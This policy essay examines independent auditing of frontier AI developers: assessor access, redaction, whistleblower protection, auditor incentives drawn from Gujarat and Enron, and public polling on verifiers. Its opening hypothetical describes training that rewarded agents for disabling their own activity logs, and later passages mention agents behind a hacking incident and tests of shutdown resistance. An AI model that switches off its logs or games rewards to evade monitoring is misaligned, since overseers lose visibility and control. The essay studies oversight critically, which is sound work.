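In a hypothetical case, an approved engineer tells an Apollo researcher that for nine days a faulty scoring program gave agents higher scores when they switched off their own activity logs. The engineer adds that the team noticed on the second day but let the training continue because stopping would have delayed a release.

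Apollo would first look for the fault in the training records. If the agreement covers the run, the records should show that agents scored higher with their logs off. Apollo would then have established the fault independently and could use it to reject the claim that training gave no incentive to subvert. If the agreement doesn't cover the run, Apollo can ask for the records, and OpenAI can refuse on one of its permitted grounds.

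It would be harder to confirm that the team knew. The best evidence might be messages on Slack, the company's internal chat system. But none of the assessors can read it, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A second engineer might give the same account, but it isn't clear whether two conversations count as independent proof. Otherwise, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest that its staff had knowingly trained a model on faulty rewards.

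OpenAI might do so, but its lawyers would have reason to advise against it, because a signed admission could become evidence in a lawsuit like the one California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against the company in the same week as the announcement. ITPro reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and accused OpenAI of putting growth before safety. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish the engineer's account.

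OpenAI would then review the draft. It could ask Apollo to remove the design of the scoring program, the name of the model and the number of affected attempts if they were confidential, but not just because they were embarrassing. It might also ask Apollo to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI wanted assessors to give companies a chance to fix problems before publication, and OpenAI's November post includes a protocol on "responsible disclosure periods". A delay makes sense for a weakness that hackers could exploit, but less so for a decision that staff made months ago.

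The public might eventually read that at least one training run had rewarded subversion, that OpenAI had removed some of the evidence, and that it had declined to confirm something an employee said. The first point would be valuable, and nobody outside OpenAI could have found it before. But readers wouldn't learn that the team had known about the fault, even though that knowledge is better evidence of how OpenAI manages risk than the fault itself.

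Employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge, which is a good reason not to publish everything they say. Financial auditors also look for other evidence before relying on what a manager tells them, but they can check the company's records and ask its bank or customers. Where Apollo lacks the records, the company under assessment decides whether to confirm an employee's statement.

### Compared with Anthropic's terms

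| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors, except customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Relevant code, training data, records and checkpoints; approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
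| Redaction | Only narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Right to object | May say what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether the removal was justified | May explain how redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions | May say whether restrictions affected its conclusions; can appeal to a board committee |

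The agreements differ mainly in how they treat information that neither side anticipated when signing. METR can look at it unless Anthropic has excluded it, while OpenAI's assessors have to ask for it, and they are unlikely to ask for records of a problem they don't know exists.

However, the table shows Anthropic at its best. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks for Anthropic, can publish only what the company approves, so Apollo's terms with OpenAI are better than SecureBio's. OpenAI also lets Transluce take disputes over redactions to a committee outside management, an option that no report of METR's agreement with Anthropic mentions. The committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation, but it will have the full report and can judge whether a redaction protects confidential information or only the company's reputation.

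### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In its November post, OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Von Arx adds that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to staff.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the assessors would get "deep access" to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims, though OpenAI doesn't claim that they will work like employees. In a statement to NPR, OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they have a process for getting OpenAI to confirm things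 they learn informally.

OpenAI also links the agreements to the White House Accord, which calls for companies to have an outsider assess whether their safety controls work as intended. thezvi accepts that the agreements may satisfy the Accord but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise. The Accord sets a low standard, and Apollo's assessment probably exceeds it because Apollo will also examine whether training encouraged the behaviour that the controls are meant to catch. The agreements don't fulfil Altman's promise, which was far more demanding.

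TecnoAndroid reports that Apollo thinks a truly independent assessment requires the same access as an employee, including to any records that a developer might prefer to hide. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, gives an example. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being switched off, only the training data can show whether the developer trained it to pass that test. Apollo can get such data where it bears on the four claims, but an assessor with a different question would have to negotiate again. One could defend OpenAI by saying that an assessor with a specific question needs specific evidence, and that wider access would mostly add to the risk of leaks.

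### The October dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. When the company announced the four agreements, Korbak wrote that Altman's words had been "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to "quietly walk back".

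Boise State Public Radio reports no reason from OpenAI for the dismissals and doesn't connect them with anything the three told evaluators. Korbak's role gave him plenty of legitimate contact with METR and Redwood, which makes a connection possible but doesn't show there was one. To establish one, an outsider would need to know which rule, if any, OpenAI accused the three of breaking, when it decided to dismiss them, and whether it treated other employees the same way for similar conduct. Korbak's criticism of the agreements doesn't depend on the reason for the dismissals, since Transluce describes its access in much the same way.

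The dismissals can affect an audit even if they had nothing to do with evaluators. An engineer who knows about a skipped test has to decide whether to mention it to Apollo, and loses nothing by keeping quiet. The engineer probably doesn't know why three colleagues lost their jobs, but does know that one of them used to deal with outside investigators.

### Can staff speak to an auditor safely?

American law protects some employees who report dangers, but mostly when they report to the government or to their own managers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law, if those employees are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate,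 but doesn't list outside assessors. AB 1405, California's new law on auditors, protects whistleblowers who work for the auditor, but not those who work for the company under audit.

OpenAI's own rules go further in some respects. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect staff from retaliation for raising concerns in good faith, and expects them to use the channels set out in the policy. According to OpenAI's website, employees can use an anonymous hotline and have the right to report to government agencies, including the California attorney general. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive public commitment from any frontier AI company at the time of its comparison. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published such a policy by then.

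But answering an auditor's question differs from raising a concern. An engineer who explains how a scoring program works may not realise that the answer reveals a problem, and may never have used a reporting channel. Even if the policy covers such a conversation, OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee-relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. So the engineer in the imagined case would be legally safer giving this information to Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, than to the company's invited assessor, Apollo.

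Under Apollo's agreement, if an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling who discusses its secrets, and the rule might stop an employee from giving away something unrelated to safety. But it also prevents an employee with a complaint about managers from raising it with Apollo in confidence.

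A legislature could fix part of the problem by adding auditors to the list of people employees can safely report to. A company could do it sooner by promising in its contract with an auditor not to punish staff for honest answers, and by letting the auditor interview them in private. Neither would make a source anonymous. If Apollo has spoken to only ten approved engineers and two of them worked on the faulty run, OpenAI could easily find out who talked.

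## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators who work in their offices, and under the FRONTIER Act the largest developers would still choose their own IVOs. Auditors in most other industries also work for the companies they check. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with a pollution regulator in India to take the choice of auditor away from a group of factories, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

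### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of the most polluting plants in Gujarat, India, have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's water and air, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The scheme was strict on paper. The regulator certified every audit team, renewed the certificate every two years and could withdraw it for a false report. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

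Nevertheless, regulators, auditors and plants all told the economists that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480 at the time) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors had presumably skipped the measurements and made up the numbers.

The experiment covered the 2009 and 2010 audits of all 473 eligible plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. For 240 plants nothing changed. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

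- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A common fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced and repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

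Repeat checks at plants under the old rules showed that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For fine particles in smoke, auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, but the repeat checks found only 19% there and 59% above it.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement wasn't because better auditors had joined the scheme.

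The plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. That figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the other group, and it falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The improvement came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to punish the pollution they reported.

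### What could AI regulators copy?

A licensing agency could fairly easily copy assignment by an outsider and payment from a common fund, since it would already have a list of qualified firms and could collect the money from developers. Choosing auditors at random would be harder because there are few to choose from. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the whole field has a few dozen organisations, and only some can test for, say, biological weapons. A new draw every year would also waste the months an auditor spends learning a developer's systems. For complex work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year.

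Repeat checks would work for some AI tests. A second team could run the same hacking test on a saved copy of the model and compare the scores. But it couldn't check the auditor's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe against the true figure, so an agency couldn't pay a Gujarat-style bonus for the judgements that matter most.

Alternatively, officials could hide a known flaw in a test model, or a falsified entry in a set of logs, and reward auditors who find it. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical scheme, in which the person paying for a report secretly changes something and sees whether the reporter notices. Planted flaws would test both skill and honesty, though auditors who are good at finding them may still miss unfamiliar ones.

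The researchers introduced their changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee and do no more work than before if there were no repeat checks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers if companies chose their own auditors. A legislature that only created a common fund therefore shouldn't expect Gujarat's results. Two years is also too short to show whether the people doing the repeat checks would eventually collude with the auditors.

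The most relevant finding for the FRONTIER Act is that auditors lied at the plants where nothing changed, even though they could lose their official certificates for it, as an IVO could lose its licence. They lied because the regulator assumed their reports were worthless and hardly reviewed them.

### Rating agencies and Arthur Andersen

Official recognition also did not prevent two larger failures in American finance. Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before 2008, banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them, and the government certified the main agencies. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how, if an analyst thought a security didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency.

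The crash alone doesn't prove that fees distorted the ratings, since many people with no fee at stake also misjudged the housing market. Better evidence comes from a study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues cite. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business to lose.

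Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that hid its debts and collapsed in December 2001. Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services. Together that was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so Andersen as a whole had little to gain by protecting one client. But Enron was a very important client for the Houston partners who handled its account. Andersen's other clients left after the scandal and the firm stopped auditing public companies in 2002, but the risk of this happening hadn't restrained the people who signed Enron's audit reports.

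In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This nonprofit corporation decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Its inspectors also choose some of each firm's audits and check the files to see whether the auditors did the necessary work. The Act restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their audit clients, but companies continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

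A similar board for AI could read an IVO's notes, repeat some of its tests and ask why it had abandoned a line of inquiry. It could discover careless work before a catastrophe exposed it. With only a handful of developers to cover, it could inspect every audit instead of a sample. It would need technical experts and secure access to any of the developer's secrets in the auditor's files.

Inspections make bad audits more likely to be discovered, but penalties must also be large enough to deter them. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000. He adds that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. A government with only two or three IVOs would have the same reason to avoid putting one out of business.

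### When does it pay to report a fault?

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault in a client's model and cares only about money. Keeping quiet puts the licence at risk, and reporting the fault puts the client at risk. The auditor will report it if

p × L > q × F

Here p is the chance that officials discover the auditor's silence, L is the licence's value in future income, q is the chance that the client leaves because of the report, and F is the client's future fees.

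As an illustration, an IVO with four clients might expect each to pay $3 million a year for five years. Each client's future fees are then worth $15 million, and the licence is worth $60 million, the total from all four. If the client is 50% likely to leave when the IVO reports the fault, reporting it costs the IVO an average of $7.5 million.

| Who chooses the auditor? | Chance of discovery | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of reporting | What pays? |
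|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client | 5% | $3 million | $7.5 million | Silence |
| The client | 20% | $12 million | $7.5 million | Reporting |
| A third party | 5% | $3 million | $0 | Reporting |
| A third party | 0% | $0 | $0 | Neither |

When the client chooses the auditor, the auditor earns more by reporting a fault only if the chance of discovery is above 12.5%. With n equally valuable clients, the licence is worth n times as much as one client, so the chance of discovery, p, must exceed q/n. An auditor with 100 clients would report the fault if that chance were just over 0.5%. Frontier AI has very few clients, so officials have to catch a much larger share of bad audits than they would in a big market. As Enron's auditors showed, the relevant number may be how many clients one partner has, not how many the whole firm has.

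If a third party assigns the auditor and the client can't dismiss it, q falls to zero, and even a small chance of discovery makes reporting a fault more profitable than hiding it. But this assumes the auditor has already found the fault. If a thorough search costs an extra $1 million and the fee is fixed, skipping the search is more profitable for an assigned auditor unless officials have more than about a 1.7% chance of noticing. This is why the repeat checks in Gujarat mattered even after the plants could no longer choose their auditors.

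The developer can also offer things other than fees. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who, during the evaluation, receives a job offer at four times his salary. Assigning auditors to developers wouldn't remove that temptation. It would also achieve less if developers could veto individual members of the audit team, as OpenAI often can now.

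Someone also has to assign auditors to companies. A government that chose them itself could send a friendly auditor to a company it favoured and a hostile one to a company that criticised it. Choosing at random from the qualified firms would prevent this, even if only three firms qualified.

Auditors care about more than money. For example, METR published its criticism of Anthropic's reasoning although it wanted to keep working with the company. But a licensing scheme will also attract people with weaker principles, and it should work even when they are the auditors.

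### Freedman against Scholl

Freedman argued for licensed verifiers in Transformer, an AI policy publication that later carried Scholl's reply. Freedman wants officials to set the standards and private experts to check whether companies meet them. According to Scholl, Freedman argued that this would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" that politicians have to make. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that companies would volunteer in return for a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Fathom has a stake in the debate because it helped to draft the FRONTIER Act (CNBC, 2026).

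Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that no independent institution would have discovered last summer's hacking incidents if the companies had kept quiet. This is slightly overstated, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. But if OpenAI had kept quiet, outsiders might never have learned whose agents were responsible.

Scholl, an independent policy analyst, replies that the facts about vaccines haven't kept vaccines out of politics. He also thinks the market would push IVOs towards speed and low cost, since their customers would want to meet only the government's minimum. The buyer of a building wants strict fire inspections because the building might burn down, but the buyer of an AI system bears little of the harm from a catastrophe and may prefer a lenient verifier.

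Each of them is partly right about politics. In support of Freedman, the White House stopped most of the American testing center's public reports in 2026, and it would have found it harder to silence several private verifiers with their own right to publish. But a political appointee would control the verifiers' licences, and the FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, which is not purely a question of fact.

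Scholl has the better evidence on the market. In Gujarat, auditors sold passing reports for less than the cost of an honest audit. Freedman also sees the danger, and told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". The two men disagree about whether a licence removes that temptation. Certification didn't remove it in Gujarat. But Scholl goes too far when he says that such a market will never be a sensible approach to safety, because the same auditors became much more honest when officials stopped plants from choosing them and checked their work.

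Some of his objections also apply more to Fathom's voluntary scheme than to the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to undergo verification.

Scholl rejects random assignment because it would end the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. It would end competition for clients, but an agency could still give firms a reason to improve by assigning more work to those that found faults others had missed. It is uncertain whether this would produce new methods. Gujarat's auditors did not need to invent any, because they used standard equipment and procedures.

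### Who the evaluators are

METR, the best known of today's evaluators, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and secured $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has written that its free use of their models and its work with unreleased ones "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reports.

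Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how well models do particular jobs, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced $40 million in new funding in August. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work of Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said it paid directly because the work was urgent, and that the money should eventually come from governments or a common fund.

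Accenture has so many clients that it could easily survive losing Anthropic. But another part of Accenture works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, so Accenture could lose much more than the evaluation fee if Faculty reports an unwelcome finding. NPR found that neither company addressed this possible conflict in its press release. Enron's auditors also had other business with their client.

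Critics also object to personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. That timing answers the objection to the August report, but METR is now assessing OpenAI again, so it matters who takes part. METR has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and that some staff on one project had close personal relationships with people at AI companies. It recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

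In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces many evaluators' funding to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and whose donors have spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes. He also points out that some of the same people have had roles at more than one evaluator or AI company. For example, a METR board member used to advise Transluce, and the head of another evaluator, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI.

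These ties could bias evaluators in opposite directions. Donors who fear extinction may prefer alarming findings, while friends and future employers at AI companies would probably prefer reassuring ones. Such ties don't prove that a particular report is wrong, and they would be hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant who used to work on nuclear power, told NPR that the experts will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess during their careers.

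The evaluators' weak bargaining position may matter more than their friendships. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model for biological risks, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

### The September letter and a common fund

The evaluators' open letter of 18 September came from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that, for evaluators to be independent, frontier developers should not own or govern the organisations that send them, or have other significant business with those organisations. It also states that embedded evaluators should not accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture would probably not meet the condition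 on other significant business.

Under the letter's rule, an evaluator's pay can't depend on its findings. A flat fee formally meets that condition, but the evaluator would still have a reason to please a developer that can decline to renew it. The letter partly makes up for this by asking each developer to admit several evaluators and let them say where they disagree. An evaluator that kept quiet about a fault would then have to worry that another would report it.

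Bak-Coleman finds similar gaps in AEF-1's questions about conflicts of interest. He writes that the questions don't cover recent employment at an AI company or pending job offers, and that donors' stakes in AI companies can stay secret. California's AB 1405 is stricter about jobs, since it bars auditors from seeking work with the company during the audit. Disclosure forms can't remove an evaluator's incentive to please the company in the hope of being invited back.

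A common fund could help with that if the people who ran it also chose the evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, initially through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants governments to contribute too, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

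The companies could easily afford the fund. Even if a thorough audit cost $5 million a year, auditing six developers would cost $30 million a year. Deciding who controls the fund would be harder. If the industry body handed out the money, an evaluator could offend one developer without losing its income, but it would still have reason to avoid offending the developers as a group. In Gujarat, the plants had no say over the fund or the choice of auditor.

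## Fathom's surveys on independent verifiers

A verifier's conclusion is only useful if people believe it. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's SB 813 and helped draft the FRONTIER Act, has been asking Americans since 2024 whom they trust to keep AI safe. Its *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that when Fathom described IVOs to respondents, 67% had a positive impression and 17% a negative one.

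### Four surveys

For its first survey, Fathom questioned 1,515 registered voters online from 1 to 5 July 2024. Democratic pollster Molly Murphy and Republican pollster Patrick Ruffini worked on it together. Fathom (2024) reported that 66% thought the government had a role in developing guardrails for AI, while 20% wanted it to stay out of the way. But 57% didn't trust the government to do the job properly. The most trusted option was a "public-private coalition" of companies, scholars and policy experts, which 65% trusted to help.

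A second survey followed that September, with 2,558 registered voters. Fathom's report *AI at the Crossroads* (2024) draws on both surveys and on 30 focus groups and interviews.

The next survey, of 2,036 people, ran from 28 August to 4 September 2025. Fathom doesn't name the pollster in *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025). Respondents rated how much they trusted each of several groups "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". The figures below combine those who answered "a lot" and "some".

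Forbes Tate Partners, a Washington lobbying and public-affairs firm, conducted the latest survey online from 29 January to 4 February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Axios gives the sample size as 2,036, the same as in 2025, which may be a coincidence or a mistake.

| Share who trust | July 2024 | August–September 2025 | January–February 2026 |
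|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 65%, for a coalition of companies, scholars and policy experts | 56% | 71% |
| Technology companies | 50% | 50% | 61% |
| Federal agencies | 45%, for "the federal government" | 42% | 51% |
| Elected officials | 39% | 35% | 37% |

Fathom writes in *AI Governance*, its post on the 2026 results, that this ranking has held in all three waves of its polling and that "the trend is strengthening". The order of the last three groups has stayed the same. But the top-ranked group in July 2024 was a coalition that included AI companies, so its 65% can't be used as an earlier figure for independent experts.

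The rise in trust between 2025 and 2026 is also suspicious. In five months, trust rose by 15 points for experts, 11 for technology companies and 9 for federal agencies. A change in the survey is the most likely explanation for such large, rapid gains across nearly every group. For example, 12% of respondents in 2025 answered "don't know" about experts. If the 2026 survey didn't offer that answer, the omission could explain about half of the experts' gain, because the 56% of respondents who trusted experts in 2025 were 64% of those who gave an opinion.

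The samples may differ too. The share of respondents who used AI at least weekly rose from 48% in 2025 to nearly two-thirds in 2026, while the share who were mainly concerned about AI fell from 33% to 23%. Either Americans' habits and views changed over one winter, or the second sample included more people who were enthusiastic about AI. Comparing groups within one survey is therefore safer than looking for a trend across surveys. The exception is September 2024 to 2025, when Fathom found almost no change in trust in companies, federal agencies or elected officials.

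### How large is the experts' lead?

Fathom writes in its 2025 report that Americans trust independent experts "far more than government or industry". The experts' lead over federal agencies was 14 points, but their lead over technology companies was only 6. Among Republicans it was 1 point, well within the margin of error.

| Share who trust, 2025 | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
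| Independent experts | 59% | 56% | 48% |
| Technology companies | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Federal agencies | 40% | 50% | 33% |

Experts have support in both parties, as Fathom claims, but Republicans trust technology companies about as much as they trust experts. However, fewer people distrusted experts (33%) than technology companies (42%).

Some summaries of the survey are misleading. Fathom's own executive summary gives trust in "the federal government" as 35%, which is the figure for elected officials in Washington. Trust in federal agencies, which would do any testing or licensing, was 42%. Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) puts technology companies second to experts, but "independent organizations" (54%) and nonprofits (51%) also ranked above the companies.

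### Describing an IVO to people who have never heard of one

Fathom apparently asked about IVOs in the 2025 survey, since it calls the two reports companions. Few respondents could have known what an IVO was, because no state had created one and California's bill still called them multistakeholder regulatory organizations. Yet 84% gave a positive or negative impression of IVOs, almost as many as had an opinion on independent experts. Most of these respondents must have formed their impression from the description.

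Fathom's published summary describes an IVO as an "independent, expert-led organization" that checks whether AI systems meet safety and accountability criteria. The government authorizes a marketplace of these organizations, and companies can volunteer for verification to show that their systems meet "heightened standards of care". If respondents read a similar description, they learned about the attractions of IVOs and none of the drawbacks. The description omits that an AI company would choose its verifier and could pay it. It also omits the legal reward for verification, a presumption of due care that was still in SB 813 in the summer of 2025.

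Fathom's earlier surveys suggest that the way a partnership is described can affect public confidence in it. In July 2024, 65% trusted the coalition of companies, scholars and policy experts. In September, only 41% were confident that government and technology companies could work together on guardrails. The questions differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the description, but mentioning scholars and policy experts probably made the coalition sound better.

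The 67% is still useful because it shows that the idea doesn't put people off when presented in what was probably a favourable form. Some proposals put people off even then. It doesn't show that people would support IVOs after hearing the case against them. It also doesn't show support for compulsory verification under the FRONTIER Act, because the scheme Fathom describes is voluntary, though some people might prefer a compulsory one.

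A better test would give a random half of respondents the usual description and tell the other half that the company also picks and pays the verifier. If support were 67% in the first group and 45% in the second, the higher figure would depend heavily on leaving that fact out. Pollsters can also present opposing arguments before asking for an opinion, as the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation did with the claim that regulation may harm innovation.

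### The Ohio and California focus groups

Fathom held four online focus groups on 6 and 7 August 2025, with Republicans and independents from Ohio and Democrats and Republicans from California. Fathom says participants spoke approvingly of a system that involved AI experts, independent organizations and the people affected.

The quoted participants had varied ideas of such a system. An Ohio independent suggested either a higher level of government or an "independent company that is looking out for our best interest". The second idea is close to an IVO, though the speaker seems to have considered a public body just as acceptable. A California Democrat preferred a bipartisan committee, with rules from the government. An Ohio Republican wanted ordinary regulation, with technology companies following ethical practices and the government setting and enforcing the rules.

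Participants also explained why they doubted existing institutions. A California Democrat said legislators weren't AI experts, and an Ohio independent called the federal government very slow. Someone among the Ohio independents also said that AI companies are driven by money and arrange things so that nobody can hold them accountable. These complaints support the case for outside expertise and independence from the companies, both of which an IVO is supposed to provide. But the complaint about money would also apply to an IVO that needed an AI company's business.

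None of the participants quoted in the 2025 report discusses an IVO by name. Four groups in two states couldn't have measured national opinion, and there was no group of Ohio Democrats or California independents. The groups are mainly useful for showing that people who like the idea of independent oversight may still expect the government to do much of it.

### Verification "even if it slows innovation"

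Almost everyone agrees that AI should be safe for children, which tells a legislator little about what they would give up for it. Fathom recognised this problem and designed the 2026 survey around it. It asked about its principles in three ways:

1. Respondents rated how important each of 20 principles was for a good future with AI.
2. They rated principles with a cost attached, such as accountability "even if this creates liability risks for companies".
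3. They chose between two positions that might conflict.

Fathom reports that 86% of respondents considered verification important "even if it slows innovation", and that 87% considered accountability important despite the risk to companies. It says support "barely moved" when it introduced these drawbacks, but its post doesn't give the figures without them, so readers can't calculate the drop.

According to Axios, support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to give up some control. This suggests that respondents paid attention to trade-offs, which makes the 86% more persuasive.

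But respondents may not have seen slower innovation as much of a sacrifice. In the same survey, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most intellectual work, until its risks are better understood. "Slower innovation" is also vague, since someone might accept a two-week delay to a new chatbot but not a year's delay to a medical tool. A Gallup question reported by Vigers and Lall in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* was more demanding because people had to choose between safety rules and speed.

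Fathom's own forced-choice question on verification had a much less decisive result. On child safety, which respondents had rated the most important subject, the executive summary of Fathom's *AI Governance* describes the public as split between requiring verification before launch and allowing faster release with continued monitoring. This split is hard to reconcile with Fathom's claim that the public puts trust and accountability first in "every question format".

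People who chose monitoring still chose a form of oversight, and one that an IVO could provide. The regular reports expected of IVOs under the FRONTIER Act are closer to monitoring than to approval before launch. The split is a stronger argument against requiring every product to pass an inspection before anyone can use it than against this kind of oversight.

### An advocate's poll

Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including AI companies. It does have a stake, because it wants its proposal to become law. In January 2026, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed one organization, Fathom, and 21 individuals as supporters of SB 813. The opponents included business groups but also the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, and the Children's Advocacy Institute. A poll showing broad public support is especially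 useful to a campaign with so few organizations behind it.

Fathom began the 2026 survey two days after California's Senate passed the bill. Its press release, *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails*, noted that state lawmakers were considering independent verification and described the results as a guide for them.

None of this means that Fathom manipulated the answers. It published several that don't help its case, including the split over verification before launch. Its interest shows more in how it interprets the answers. In its 2025 report, Fathom presents IVOs as a way to act on respondents' trust in independent experts. But a respondent who trusts "independent subject matter experts, including those from groups representing the public interest" may be thinking of a university scientist, while an IVO could be a firm whose entire income comes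 from the companies it verifies.

### The missing government inspectorate

Fathom asked respondents whether they trusted federal or state agencies, but it doesn't report asking them to choose between a licensed private verifier and a government inspectorate with its own scientists. Low trust in today's agencies doesn't show which of the two people would prefer. In July 2024, 83% of voters were concerned that the government lacked the expertise to set effective guardrails, and 79% were concerned that policymakers were too slow. An inspectorate with enough specialists would address the first concern, though perhaps not the second.

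Trust in agencies also seems to depend on who is president. In July 2024, under President Biden, 61% of Republicans didn't trust the government to create guardrails properly, compared with 48% of Democrats. In 2025, under President Trump, 44% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats distrusted federal agencies to do it. The questions weren't identical, but the reversal suggests that many respondents were judging the administration. People might answer differently about an inspectorate with a fixed-term director and a duty to publish. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, by Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, explains how researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, looked more directly at which kinds of institution people would trust with oversight.

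Distrust of government is also a problem for IVOs, because officials would decide which organisations get a licence. The 49% who distrusted federal agencies in 2025 would have to trust a federal agency to pick honest verifiers and remove bad ones. Fathom could ask whether a government licence makes people trust a private verifier more or less. If the answer is less, the high ratings for independent experts may not apply to licensed IVOs.

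## National polls on who should check AI

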